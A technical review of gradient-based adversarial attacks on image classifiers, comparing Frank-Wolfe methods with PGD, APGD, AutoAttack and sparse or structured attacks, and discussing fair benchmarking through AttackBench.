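*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced Adaptive Auto Attack, which chooses better starting points for PGD. An earlier method picks a random direction in the space of logits, takes a few steps that push the model's output that way, and starts PGD from there. Liu, Cheng and colleagues found that the directions leading to successful attacks were unevenly distributed. On many models, successful starts tended to lower the true class's logit. Their attack uses random directions in the first round and then favours the signs that worked. It also drops the images with the lowest loss, discarding a larger share at each restart, and uses the saved iterations on the rest.

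On 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 defences, Adaptive Auto Attack reduced accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points more than AutoAttack on average, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. On Carmon's model, it left 59.42% accuracy, compared with 59.53% for AutoAttack. It took about 200 backward passes per test image, while AutoAttack took 1,170. The saving was much smaller on some defences where PGD performed badly. On Feature Scatter, for example, Adaptive Auto Attack needed only 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

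*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, which builds an ensemble of attacks automatically. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack, with a number of iterations, that breaks the most additional images per iteration. Liu, Peng and Tang limited the total to 1,000 iterations and built the ℓ∞ ensemble on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. They tested their ensembles on 45 defences from RobustBench without further tuning. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models, AutoAE gave robust accuracies 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, a difference of one to nine images out of 10,000.

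Conjugate-gradient attacks change the optimiser instead. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) found that their attack broke more images than APGD on most robust models, in fewer iterations. They attribute the gain to a more diverse search. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* extends the idea by moving consecutive search points further apart. The resulting attack outperformed the original, particularly on ImageNet models.

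Al-Najjar and Jelasity made untargeted APGD almost as strong as the targeted version. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), they use cross-entropy for the gradient computed before the main loop and DLR from then on. A refined version adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class the model ranks tenth. The table shows accuracy for five robust networks at 8/255, with the attack's running time in brackets.

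| Dataset and network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | Refined hybrid | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% (275 s) | 67.29% (1,938 s) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 70.74% (1,372 s) | 70.73% (9,897 s) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% (215 s) | 38.81% (1,241 s) |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% (742 s) | 64.02% (4,965 s) |
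| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% (648 s) | 31.28% (3,294 s) |

The hybrid attack was five to seven times faster than targeted APGD, and within 0.2 points of it except on SVHN. An attack that used the reverse order, DLR and then cross-entropy, was weaker than ordinary DLR on all five networks.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) introduces the Probability Margin Attack, which also changes the loss. It measures the margin between the true class and its competitors in probabilities instead of logits, and it outperformed the best earlier single attacks.

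The ensembles that Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026 are the newest alternative. A greedy rule similar to AutoAE's divides a fixed number of forward and backward passes among minimum-norm attacks. With 12,000 passes per image, the ℓ∞ ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models not used to build it, and with 4,000 it did so on nine. The score covers the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, so it doesn't show how many more images the ensemble would break at 8/255.

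The largest ℓ∞ ensemble uses 7,500 of its 12,000 passes for APGD adapted to find minimum-norm perturbations. After the first runs, almost all of that allocation goes to random restarts, and only 100 passes go to targeted runs. AutoAttack relies much more on targeting, so targeting is evidently not the only way to diversify a search.

### How much the optimiser matters

Most of the measured gains come from the choice of loss, target classes and starting point. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's simpler hybrid differs from untargeted DLR only in the loss used for one gradient, yet it lowered accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 network by 0.56 points. That is more than APGD gained over PGD on any of Croce and Hein's four adversarially trained models.

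Liu, Cheng and colleagues provide similar evidence. They gave several attacks 500 iterations per image and the same margin loss. On one robust WideResNet, accuracy was 60.65% under PGD and 60.77% under iterative FGSM. Adaptive starting points lowered both figures by about one point, to 59.61% and 59.66%. Adding image discarding brought them to 59.51% and 59.50%, leaving almost no difference between the two base attacks.

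The conjugate-gradient results are the main evidence that the choice of optimiser matters. They show that a new update rule can find adversarial examples for images on which APGD fails. Frank-Wolfe might do so too, although APGD already begins with something very close to a Frank-Wolfe attack.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, a sign step of 2ε takes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to or beyond the limit, wherever it started. The projection then sets its change to +ε or −ε. This is exactly the corner that the Frank-Wolfe oracle returns. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, APGD's update at that step size is

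δ_new = P(δ + 0.75(ε · sign(g) − δ) + 0.25(δ − δ_previous))

The first two terms inside the projection are a Frank-Wolfe step with γ = 0.75, and the last adds momentum. APGD uses this update until it first halves its step size, which can't happen before iteration 22.

By the same identity, part of Croce and Hein's PGD comparison is also an indirect test of Frank-Wolfe on adversarially trained models. PGD with a fixed step of 2ε is Frank-Wolfe with γ = 1 at every step, so it moves from corner to corner. PGD with the same step size and APGD's momentum is the γ = 0.75 version above. All the attacks in the table used cross-entropy, 100 iterations and five restarts.

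| Model | Frank-Wolfe form, γ = 1 | Frank-Wolfe form, γ = 0.75 with momentum | Best PGD with a smaller step | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 63.15% | 61.84% | 61.79% | 61.47% |
| Rice | 57.55% | 56.81% | 56.78% | 56.76% |
| Engstrom | 53.30% | 51.85% | 51.87% | 51.52% |
| Mądry | 46.46% | 44.99% | 44.81% | 44.56% |

The version with momentum came within 0.2 points of the best PGD attack on every model and within 0.5 points of APGD. The version that jumped between corners was clearly weaker. Neither version uses the usual decreasing weights, so a standard Frank-Wolfe attack could do somewhat better or worse. But the results support the earlier guess that Frank-Wolfe roughly matches a well-run PGD attack and is slightly weaker than APGD. They also suggest that changing a Frank-Wolfe attack's loss or target classes would help more than refining its step rule.

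Large steps can look better on models with misleading gradients. On Feature Scatter, accuracy was 57.31% under the γ = 1 form and 62.03% under APGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein suggest that large steps act as a kind of informed random search. AutoAttack reduced accuracy on the same model to 36.64%, so a Frank-Wolfe attack could beat APGD there by almost five points and still be more than 20 points weaker than AutoAttack.

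### A baseline for each level of compute

The right baseline depends on how many gradients the experimenter can compute. The Frank-Wolfe attack should use the same loss, starting points and target classes as its baseline wherever possible, so that the comparison tests the optimiser.

**With low compute, about 100 gradients per image,** one run of Al-Najjar and Jelasity's refined hybrid APGD is a good choice because it takes about as long as ordinary untargeted APGD and is stronger. Cutting iterations further has a noticeable effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports accuracies about 0.5 points above the RobustBench figures after reducing the attacks from 100 to 40 steps and leaving out FAB. An error of that size is acceptable for a rough check of a model, but it is as large as many differences between attacks.

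**With medium compute, up to about 1,000 gradients per image,** targeted APGD with nine target classes and 100 iterations each is the attack to compare against. On the four adversarially trained models above, it came within 0.24 points of the full ensemble. Square Attack is worth adding for MNIST or for any model whose gradients may be unreliable. Adaptive Auto Attack is a good second baseline because it needs fewer gradients and is usually stronger, but it allocates iterations unevenly, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the optimiser.

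With **full compute**, a Frank-Wolfe attack should be compared with the standard version of AutoAttack, which also makes the result comparable with published figures, and with Adaptive Auto Attack or AutoAE. The comparison should also count the images that only Frank-Wolfe breaks. Unless that number is close to zero, the attack can be useful in an ensemble even if it is weaker on its own. An overall gain of 0.1 points over AutoAttack would only match what Adaptive Auto Attack achieved in 2022.

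## Sparse, structured and Wasserstein perturbations

Frank-Wolfe saves almost no time under an ℓ∞ budget because the projection it avoids is only a clip. Projection is harder under other budgets, and some attacks have approximated it in ways that made the attacks weaker. Frank-Wolfe could have an advantage under these budgets if its linear minimisation oracle is easier to compute than the exact projection. However, PGD-style attacks have mostly been stronger in the few direct comparisons on adversarially trained models.

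### ℓ1 budgets and the pixel range

An ℓ1 attack must stay within its budget and keep every colour value between 0 and 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein show that attacks are weaker when they treat these two limits separately.

Suppose an image has three pixels with values (0.9, 0.4, 0.5), the gradient is (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) and the ℓ1 budget is 1. The basic oracle puts the whole budget on the first pixel, which would raise it to 1.9. Clipping the pixel to 1 leaves a change of only 0.1, so the linear approximation of the loss rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

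The range-respecting oracle described earlier takes the pixels in order of gradient size. It raises the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.6, as far as each can go, and lowers the third by the remaining 0.3:

v = (0.1, 0.6, −0.3)

The linear approximation now rises by 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.29, almost six times as much. (The formula in the paper sorts the gradient entries from smallest to largest, which appears to be a misprint.)

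Croce and Hein calculate that, for an image with random colour values, the best direction changes more than 2ε values on average, or more than 24 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 12. A Frank-Wolfe attack with this oracle could therefore change about two dozen new values per step, instead of one with the basic oracle.

PGD has a similar problem. SLIDE and another earlier ℓ1 attack projected onto the ℓ1 budget and then clipped the result to the pixel range. Suppose a step brings the perturbation in the three-pixel example to (1, 0.6, −0.4). The ℓ1 projection shrinks every change by about 0.33, to (0.67, 0.27, −0.07), and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.27, −0.07), which uses only 0.43 of the budget. The exact projection onto both limits together gives (0.1, 0.55, −0.35), which uses all of it.

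The exact projection requires little more than sorting the values, and its running time scales like that of the ordinary ℓ1 projection, so avoiding it would save little time.

Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, combines the exact projection with updates that change a varying number of values. It starts by changing a fifth of the values, or 614 in a CIFAR-10 image. After every 4% of the run, it resets the number of values it changes to two-thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. If this number has hardly fallen since the last check, the attack divides its step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it returns to the initial step size of ε and restarts from the best perturbation. The stronger version also uses a budget of 3ε for the first 30% of its iterations and 2ε for the next 30%, then ε for the rest.

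The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 12. SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD each ran for 100 iterations. ℓ1-AutoAttack runs ℓ1-APGD more times, with two losses, and adds FAB and an ℓ1 version of Square Attack.

| Model | Trained against | Clean | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | ℓ1 | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Maini et al. | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
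| Rice et al. | ℓ2 | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Carmon et al. | ℓ∞ | 90.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| Engstrom et al. | ℓ∞ | 88.7% | 14.2% | 8.0% | 4.9% |

ℓ1-APGD left 3.5 to 6.6 points less accuracy than SLIDE on these models. In tests on two robust models, it was stronger with 25 iterations than the earlier PGD attacks were with 100.

On the ℓ1-trained model, however, five older attacks together reduced accuracy to 59.7%, compared with 60.3% under ℓ1-AutoAttack. Croce and Hein trained this model on ℓ1-APGD perturbations and suspect it overfitted slightly to that attack.

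The best direction in Croce and Hein's analysis is the point that the range-respecting oracle returns, which changes only a few values. They decided that PGD updates this sparse would make slow progress in a typical run, so ℓ1-APGD starts with updates that change hundreds of values. Frank-Wolfe might be slow for the same reason, although each of its targets uses the whole budget if the pixel range allows it. Croce and Hein didn't test a Frank-Wolfe attack.

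### Low-rank perturbations

*Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) limits the perturbation's nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of a colour channel treated as a matrix. Any matrix is a weighted sum of simple patterns in which every row is a multiple of the same row, and the singular values are the weights. A small budget therefore favours perturbations made of a few such patterns. On an image, these perturbations look like a slight blur.

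Frank-Wolfe has a computational advantage under this constraint because its oracle needs only the pattern with the largest singular value in the gradient, which it multiplies by the budget. Projection requires all the singular values and their patterns.

Kazemi and colleagues also describe a version that confines the blur to chosen regions by dividing the image into groups of pixels and perturbing only one group at each step. Their formula picks the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but the exact oracle would pick the one with the largest singular value. If one group has singular values 3 and 3 and another has 5 and 0, the formula picks the first, where the linear gain is 3 per unit of budget, although the second would give 5.

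The CIFAR-10 attacks targeted three networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. All the multi-step attacks used 20 iterations, and PGD had the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ | Frank-Wolfe, nuclear radius 1 | Frank-Wolfe, nuclear radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25% | 49.95% | 44.28% | 3.06% |
| WideResNet | 85.10% | 52.49% | 43.16% | 2.82% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 53.01% | 40.97% | 2.64% |

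The accuracies of about 3% are less impressive given the size of the perturbations. On the ResNet-18, the perturbations at radius 3 had an average ℓ2 length of 3.37, twice PGD's 1.68. The result at radius 1 is more interesting because accuracy was 5.7 points lower than under PGD with a shorter average length of 1.38.

Kazemi and colleagues claim that their attack reduces an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to near-zero accuracy on ImageNet with about half of PGD's ℓ2 distortion. At radius 1, however, the attack lowered accuracy only from 50.02% to 38.3%, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.45. PGD at 2/255 lowered it to 42.07%, with an average distortion of 2.97. The near-zero accuracy must therefore come from a larger radius.

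ℓ2 distortion is a poor basis for comparing these attacks, because ℓ∞ PGD doesn't try to keep it small. At 2/255, the longest possible perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of 3.04, and PGD's average was already 98% of that. An ℓ2 attack would be a better baseline. The lengths reported for radius 1 fit a separate nuclear budget for each of the three colour channels, which would allow an ℓ2 length of up to √3, or 1.73. Every perturbation within that nuclear budget also fits an ℓ2 budget of 1.73, so a sufficiently strong ℓ2 attack should do at least as well.

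A separate nuclear-norm budget for each channel would also explain an odd result on models with certified ℓ2 robustness from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A smoothed ResNet-18 had 52.26% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, but only 48.66% accuracy under the nuclear-norm attack at radius 0.25. Accuracy could not fall below the certified level if every perturbation were within the certified ℓ2 radius. With a budget of 0.25 per channel, a perturbation's ℓ2 length could reach 0.43.

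Attacking a model trained for another norm can show how far its robustness extends. Breaking such a model is weak evidence that the attack is strong, because the training gives little reason to expect resistance under the new constraint. In Croce and Hein's ℓ1 tests, even SLIDE reduced the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained model to 14.2%, and better attacks broke most of the remaining images. To show that the nuclear-norm Frank-Wolfe attack is strong, Kazemi and colleagues would need to compare it with another attack under the same nuclear-norm budget, ideally on a model trained against such perturbations.

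Their results show that the ranking of the attacks can vary a lot. On the ResNet-18 with ME-Net, a defence that hides random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, Frank-Wolfe at radius 1 left 29.66% accuracy and PGD only 4.99%.

### Wasserstein budgets

The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount of brightness multiplied by the distance it moves. Shifting an object slightly gives a small Wasserstein distance, even though many pixel values change. At a radius of 0.005, an attack could move half a percent of the image's total brightness by one pixel.

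*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) introduces a PGD attack and a Frank-Wolfe attack for this constraint. Both optimize a transport plan, a table of how much brightness moves from each pixel to each other pixel. The full table would have billions of entries for an ImageNet image, so the attacks move brightness only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood.

A 2019 attack used PGD with an approximate projection. Wu and colleagues tested that projection on two random images at a distance of 0.797. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a distance of 0.5, but the approximation gave 0.267 to 0.437, depending on its settings. With a radius of 1, the projection should have changed nothing, but it reduced the distance to between 0.356 and 0.555. When the attack took small steps, the projection therefore kept pulling the image back towards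 the original, and the attack made almost no progress.

The new attacks replace the approximation with a search for a single number, the penalty on moving brightness. For a given penalty, the best plan for each pixel is easy to compute. If the total work exceeds the budget, the search raises the penalty; otherwise, it lowers it. About 15 rounds are enough for either the projection or the Frank-Wolfe oracle. Each round takes two to three times longer for the projection because the projection has to sort the entries for each pixel.

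The Lagrange multiplier on the transport budget doesn't always determine the Frank-Wolfe target. Suppose a pixel has brightness 1, moving all of it to a neighbour would raise the linear approximation by 2, and the budget allows only half of it to move. When the multiplier is 2, all amounts are equally good to move, so a rounding error could send all the brightness across and exceed the budget. Wu and colleagues add a small smoothing term that makes the choice unique. This makes their oracle slightly approximate, whereas their projection is exact up to numerical precision.

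The table shows accuracy under the three attacks at a radius of 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST. For the earlier attack, it gives accuracy under the strongest setting that ran without numerical problems.

| Dataset and model | Earlier PGD | PGD, exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 80.1% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
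| CIFAR-10, trained on earlier PGD | 81.0% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| MNIST, standard | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 86.8% | 59.7% | 66.8% |
| MNIST, trained on earlier PGD | 86.5% | 0.6% | 39.6% |

The study's best-known result, the drop in accuracy from 65.6% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, comes from a standard model and doesn't involve Frank-Wolfe. The exact projection probably explains most of the drop, although the new PGD attack also searches over transport plans instead of pixel values. Frank-Wolfe brought accuracy down to almost the same level without any projection during the search.

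On the adversarially trained models, PGD was stronger than Frank-Wolfe in three of four cases. On CIFAR-10, attack success saturated on the standard model, where PGD's lead shrank from 3.2 points at a radius of 0.001 to 0.3 at 0.005. On the model trained with Frank-Wolfe, PGD's lead grew from 0.6 to 5.8 points over the same range.

Part of that lead may come from the training, because this model, like Croce and Hein's ℓ1 model, was trained with the attack that later looked weaker. On the CIFAR-10 model trained with the earlier PGD attack, Frank-Wolfe was one point stronger than exact PGD. Wu and colleagues suggest that Frank-Wolfe's approximate oracle and step-size rule could also explain why it was slightly weaker on standard models. They left the step-size rule at its default while tuning PGD's step size.

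The last row of the table shows a different problem. Both new attacks ignore the pixel range during the search and correct the transport plan at the end. Frank-Wolfe reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to 0.0% before this correction, but only to 39.6% after it. Accuracy after correction even rose with the budget, from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to this 39.6%. The search had found perturbations that depended on pixel values outside the valid range, and the correction made many of them harmless. A Frank-Wolfe oracle that included the range, as in the ℓ1 example, might avoid this, but it would be harder to compute.

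Frank-Wolfe was useful for training. At the radii in the table, the models trained with it kept at least 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 59.7% on MNIST under all three attacks. The models trained with the earlier attack kept 41.2% and 0.6%.

### Counting changed pixels

An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels or colour values may change, but usually not how much each may change within the valid range. The allowed set is not convex. With a budget of one pixel, for example, two perturbations that each change a different pixel are allowed, but their average changes both pixels and is not allowed. An ordinary Frank-Wolfe step can therefore break the budget.

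*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) adapts Frank-Wolfe to sparse attacks by limiting both the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes. It reports that the attack largely outperforms earlier sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), SAIF splits the perturbation into a mask, which selects the pixels, and a set of magnitudes, and updates each with Frank-Wolfe.

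Sparse-PGD also separates the perturbation into magnitudes and a mask. It updates the magnitudes with ordinary sign steps. To choose the mask, it gives every pixel a continuous score, improves the scores by gradient ascent and selects the pixels with the highest scores. Small changes in the scores often leave the selection unchanged, so the attack draws new random scores if the mask stays the same for three iterations and the model still classifies the image correctly. One version updates only the magnitudes of the selected pixels. The other also updates those of unselected pixels, so that they have useful magnitudes if the mask later includes them.

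Zhong and Liu tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels. The table includes one model for each type of training and shows the better of the two Sparse-PGD versions. Sparse-RS is a random search that uses no gradients.

| Trained against | Clean | SAIF | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard) | 93.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.4% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 6.7% |
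| ℓ2 | 95.2% | 59.6% | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| ℓ1 | 80.7% | 55.6% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| ℓ0 | 89.8% | 84.9% | 81.7% | 61.8% |

SAIF is the clearest example of a Frank-Wolfe attack that works well on a standard model but fails on robust ones. It came within 3.2 points of Sparse-PGD on the standard model but was 28.6 to 47.6 points behind on the models trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. Zhong and Liu attribute the larger gap to SAIF getting stuck in poor local solutions. Counting only the number of changed pixels may also put SAIF at a disadvantage, because it is designed to keep changes small as well as few.

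The ℓ0 model in the last row was trained on Sparse-PGD perturbations. Sparse-PGD left it with 81.7% accuracy, but Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, found adversarial examples for about 2,000 more of the 10,000 test images. This gap is much larger than the one for Croce and Hein's ℓ1 model, so a model should not be tested only with the attack used to train it. Zhong and Liu combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack, which left the model with 61.7% accuracy.

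σ-zero, the attack that Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, introduced, looks for the smallest number of changed colour values that causes an error. Counting changes gives no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

sum over i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + 0.001)

A change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 to this sum, close to a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. Each step reduces the sum and, if the model still classifies the image correctly, the true class's lead over the other classes. The attack then sets changes below a threshold to zero. If the image is misclassified, the attack raises the threshold to remove more changes. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold.

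σ-zero needed to change a median of 11 of the 3,072 values in an image on Carmon and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model, and 32 on Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained model. For three ℓ∞-trained ImageNet models, the medians were between 3 and 23 out of about 150,000 values.

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with Sparse-PGD at fixed budgets, using 1,000 iterations for each. With at most 24 changed values, σ-zero left Carmon's model with 22.9% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. The results were closer on Croce and Hein's model, at 61.3% for σ-zero and 63.8% for Sparse-PGD. On another ℓ1-trained model, Sparse-PGD left accuracy 0.2 points lower than σ-zero did. These budgets count individual colour values, so they are stricter than Zhong and Liu's limit of 20 pixels, which allows up to 60 changed values.

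## Running a fair comparison of two attacks

One attack can appear stronger than another because the other was run with a poor step size, fewer gradient evaluations or an unfavourable perturbation budget. The result can also depend on how strength is measured. Suppose attacks A and B each search for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel an image, and both are run on the same five images. The table gives invented perturbation sizes in units of 1/255.

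| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Success at 8/255 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 60% | 5 | 5.4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 20 | 80% | 6 | 8.4 |

B leads only at budgets between 7/255 and 9/255. That range includes the usual budget of 8/255, where B looks clearly stronger even though A missed the fourth image by only 1/255. A success rate at one budget doesn't show how close the failures came or how much room the successes had to spare.

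A does better on the median, but the median depends only on the middle image. B's median would still be 6 even if B had needed 200/255 for the last image. The median is also a poor measure for a strongly robust model, because if more than half the images survive at 8/255, the median is a perturbation larger than the threat model allows.

A plot of accuracy against the budget shows all these distances at once. The area under the curve is the mean smallest perturbation, counting images the model already gets wrong as zero. The curve doesn't show which images each attack broke, so two attacks with identical curves could succeed on quite different images.

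Frank-Wolfe and PGD normally run with a fixed perturbation budget, so their average distortion doesn't measure the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. To compare the attacks on that measure, an experimenter has to run both at a series of budgets.

### Equal budgets and the optimality score

*AttackBench* (Cinà et al., last revised in 2025) gives each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image in total, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. Limiting the number of steps would be less fair, because some attacks make several passes per step and others use passes for restarts or for tuning their settings.

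AttackBench enforces the limit by wrapping the model in code that counts every pass. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but gets no more information about the model. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found during the run. Many implementations return the last point instead, which can be worse. This matters for Frank-Wolfe because its loss can fall between iterations.

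Fixed-budget attacks need a search to find their smallest successful perturbation. Under ℓ∞, AttackBench starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has a budget that fails and one that succeeds, it repeatedly tries the midpoint. If an attack needs a budget of 6/255 to succeed on an image, the search would try 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then 6/255, 5/255 and so on. After all ten runs, the interval would be 0.06/255 wide. The runs share the 2,000 passes, which leaves about 100 steps for each. A Frank-Wolfe attack could use the same search.

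The optimality score compares an attack's accuracy curve with that of an ideal ensemble, which takes the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. With ρ for the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ for the smallest budget at which the ensemble breaks every image, the score is

(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the ensemble's curve)

The product ρε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack broke nothing. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.04, and the areas are 0.015 for the attack and 0.012 for the ensemble. The score is

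(0.9 × 0.04 − 0.015) / (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.012) = 0.021 / 0.024 = 0.875

The attack therefore achieved 87.5% of the ensemble's reduction in area. A score of 1 means that it matched the ensemble at every budget, and 0 means that it broke nothing at budgets up to ε₀. (One version of the formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, which would be zero, but the accompanying text defines it as clean accuracy.)

The score depends on the other attacks tested. If all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples, every score is too high. The score also gives equal weight to all budgets up to ε₀, and the single image that is hardest to break determines ε₀. An attack can therefore have a high score and still be slightly weaker than another attack at the budget of interest.

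Scionis and colleagues saw this with their largest ℓ∞ ensemble, which did at least as well as AutoAttack on most models. But at the standard budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models held back for testing, and on average it left accuracy 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack did.

### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models include an undefended WideResNet, an adversarially trained model from Wang and colleagues, and a defence known to mask its gradients. (The AttackBench website counts 815 comparisons, but the numbers given in the paper for the two datasets add up to only 650.)

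Under ℓ0, σ-zero had the highest average score on both datasets, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. The table shows the leading attacks on CIFAR-10 under the other norms. ALMA, DDN, FMN and PDPGD are gradient-based minimum-norm attacks.

| Norm | Average over five models | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | ALMA and FMN, 97% | Targeted APGD, APGD and PDPGD, 97% |
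| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | ALMA and targeted APGD, 98.9% | ALMA, 98.4% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.8% |

Targeted APGD also led under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, with 99.2%. It is therefore a demanding opponent for Frank-Wolfe on both kinds of model.

Averages can mislead someone who wants to test an adversarially trained model, because an attack with a lower average can be the better choice for a particular kind of model. Under ℓ2, ALMA was the best attack on Wang's model and tied for best on the undefended one, but its average over the five models was only 76%, pulled down by a score of 37.6% on the model that masks its gradients.

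The scores also separate attacks on an undefended model when their success rates are nearly equal. With no limit on the perturbation, FGSM fooled the undefended WideResNet on 99.8% of images and iterative FGSM on all of them, but their ℓ∞ optimality scores were 56.2% and 98.4%. Good attacks differed more on Wang's robust model, where targeted APGD scored 3.9 points higher than one version of PGD, compared with 2.6 points higher on the undefended model.

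Two versions of the same attack could differ much more than two different attacks. The original ℓ1 version of APGD averaged 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a widely used library, averaged 25.6%. On Wang's model, the original scored 97% and ART's version scored 3%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of five restarts instead of one, which used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets.

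On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 97.0%, compared with 39.1% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. Switching between these losses usually changes robust accuracy by only a few points on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, so other differences in the code may have contributed. A paper that compares Frank-Wolfe with "APGD" should therefore name the library, its version and all the settings.

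Cinà and colleagues also list five programming errors:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes unless every starting point is already misclassified.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails on a whole batch if one image's label equals the number of classes.
- The ℓ1 version of FAB in TorchAttacks crashes because its code handles only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in one function.
- ART's version of JSMA, a sparse attack, has no untargeted mode.
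- The ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox crashes during its projection step.

The detailed results suggest a problem with the scores of failed attacks. APGD from TorchAttacks made one forward pass per image, computed no gradients and broke none of the images that the models had classified correctly. The formula should give it a score of zero, but its listed ℓ∞ scores are 66.0% on the undefended model and 63.2% on Wang's. The faulty FAB code has similar ℓ1 scores, 61% and 59%. Scores near the top of the ranking should be less affected, because those attacks succeeded on nearly every image, but a mid-range score could belong to an attack that broke no images.

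None of the 20 attacks was a Frank-Wolfe method. Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have since released the benchmark as a software package, described in *AttackBenchLib*, which doesn't list one either. One would be easy to add, because the package accepts any function that takes a model, images and labels and returns perturbed images. The package can also load models from RobustBench.

Frank-Wolfe's step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, and its step size shrinks during the run. Cinà and colleagues found these two features in most of the top-ranked attacks, which is a reason to test Frank-Wolfe properly, though weaker attacks may share them.

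### A protocol for testing Frank-Wolfe against APGD

A useful first test would be on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where APGD is strong and no direct comparison seems to exist. The experimenter needs at least five adversarially trained RobustBench models with different architectures and training methods. Carmon's WideResNet is a good one to include because results for many other attacks on it are available. None of the models should have been trained on either attack, since a model can become unusually resistant to the attack it trained on. An undefended model is useful only for checking that the code works.

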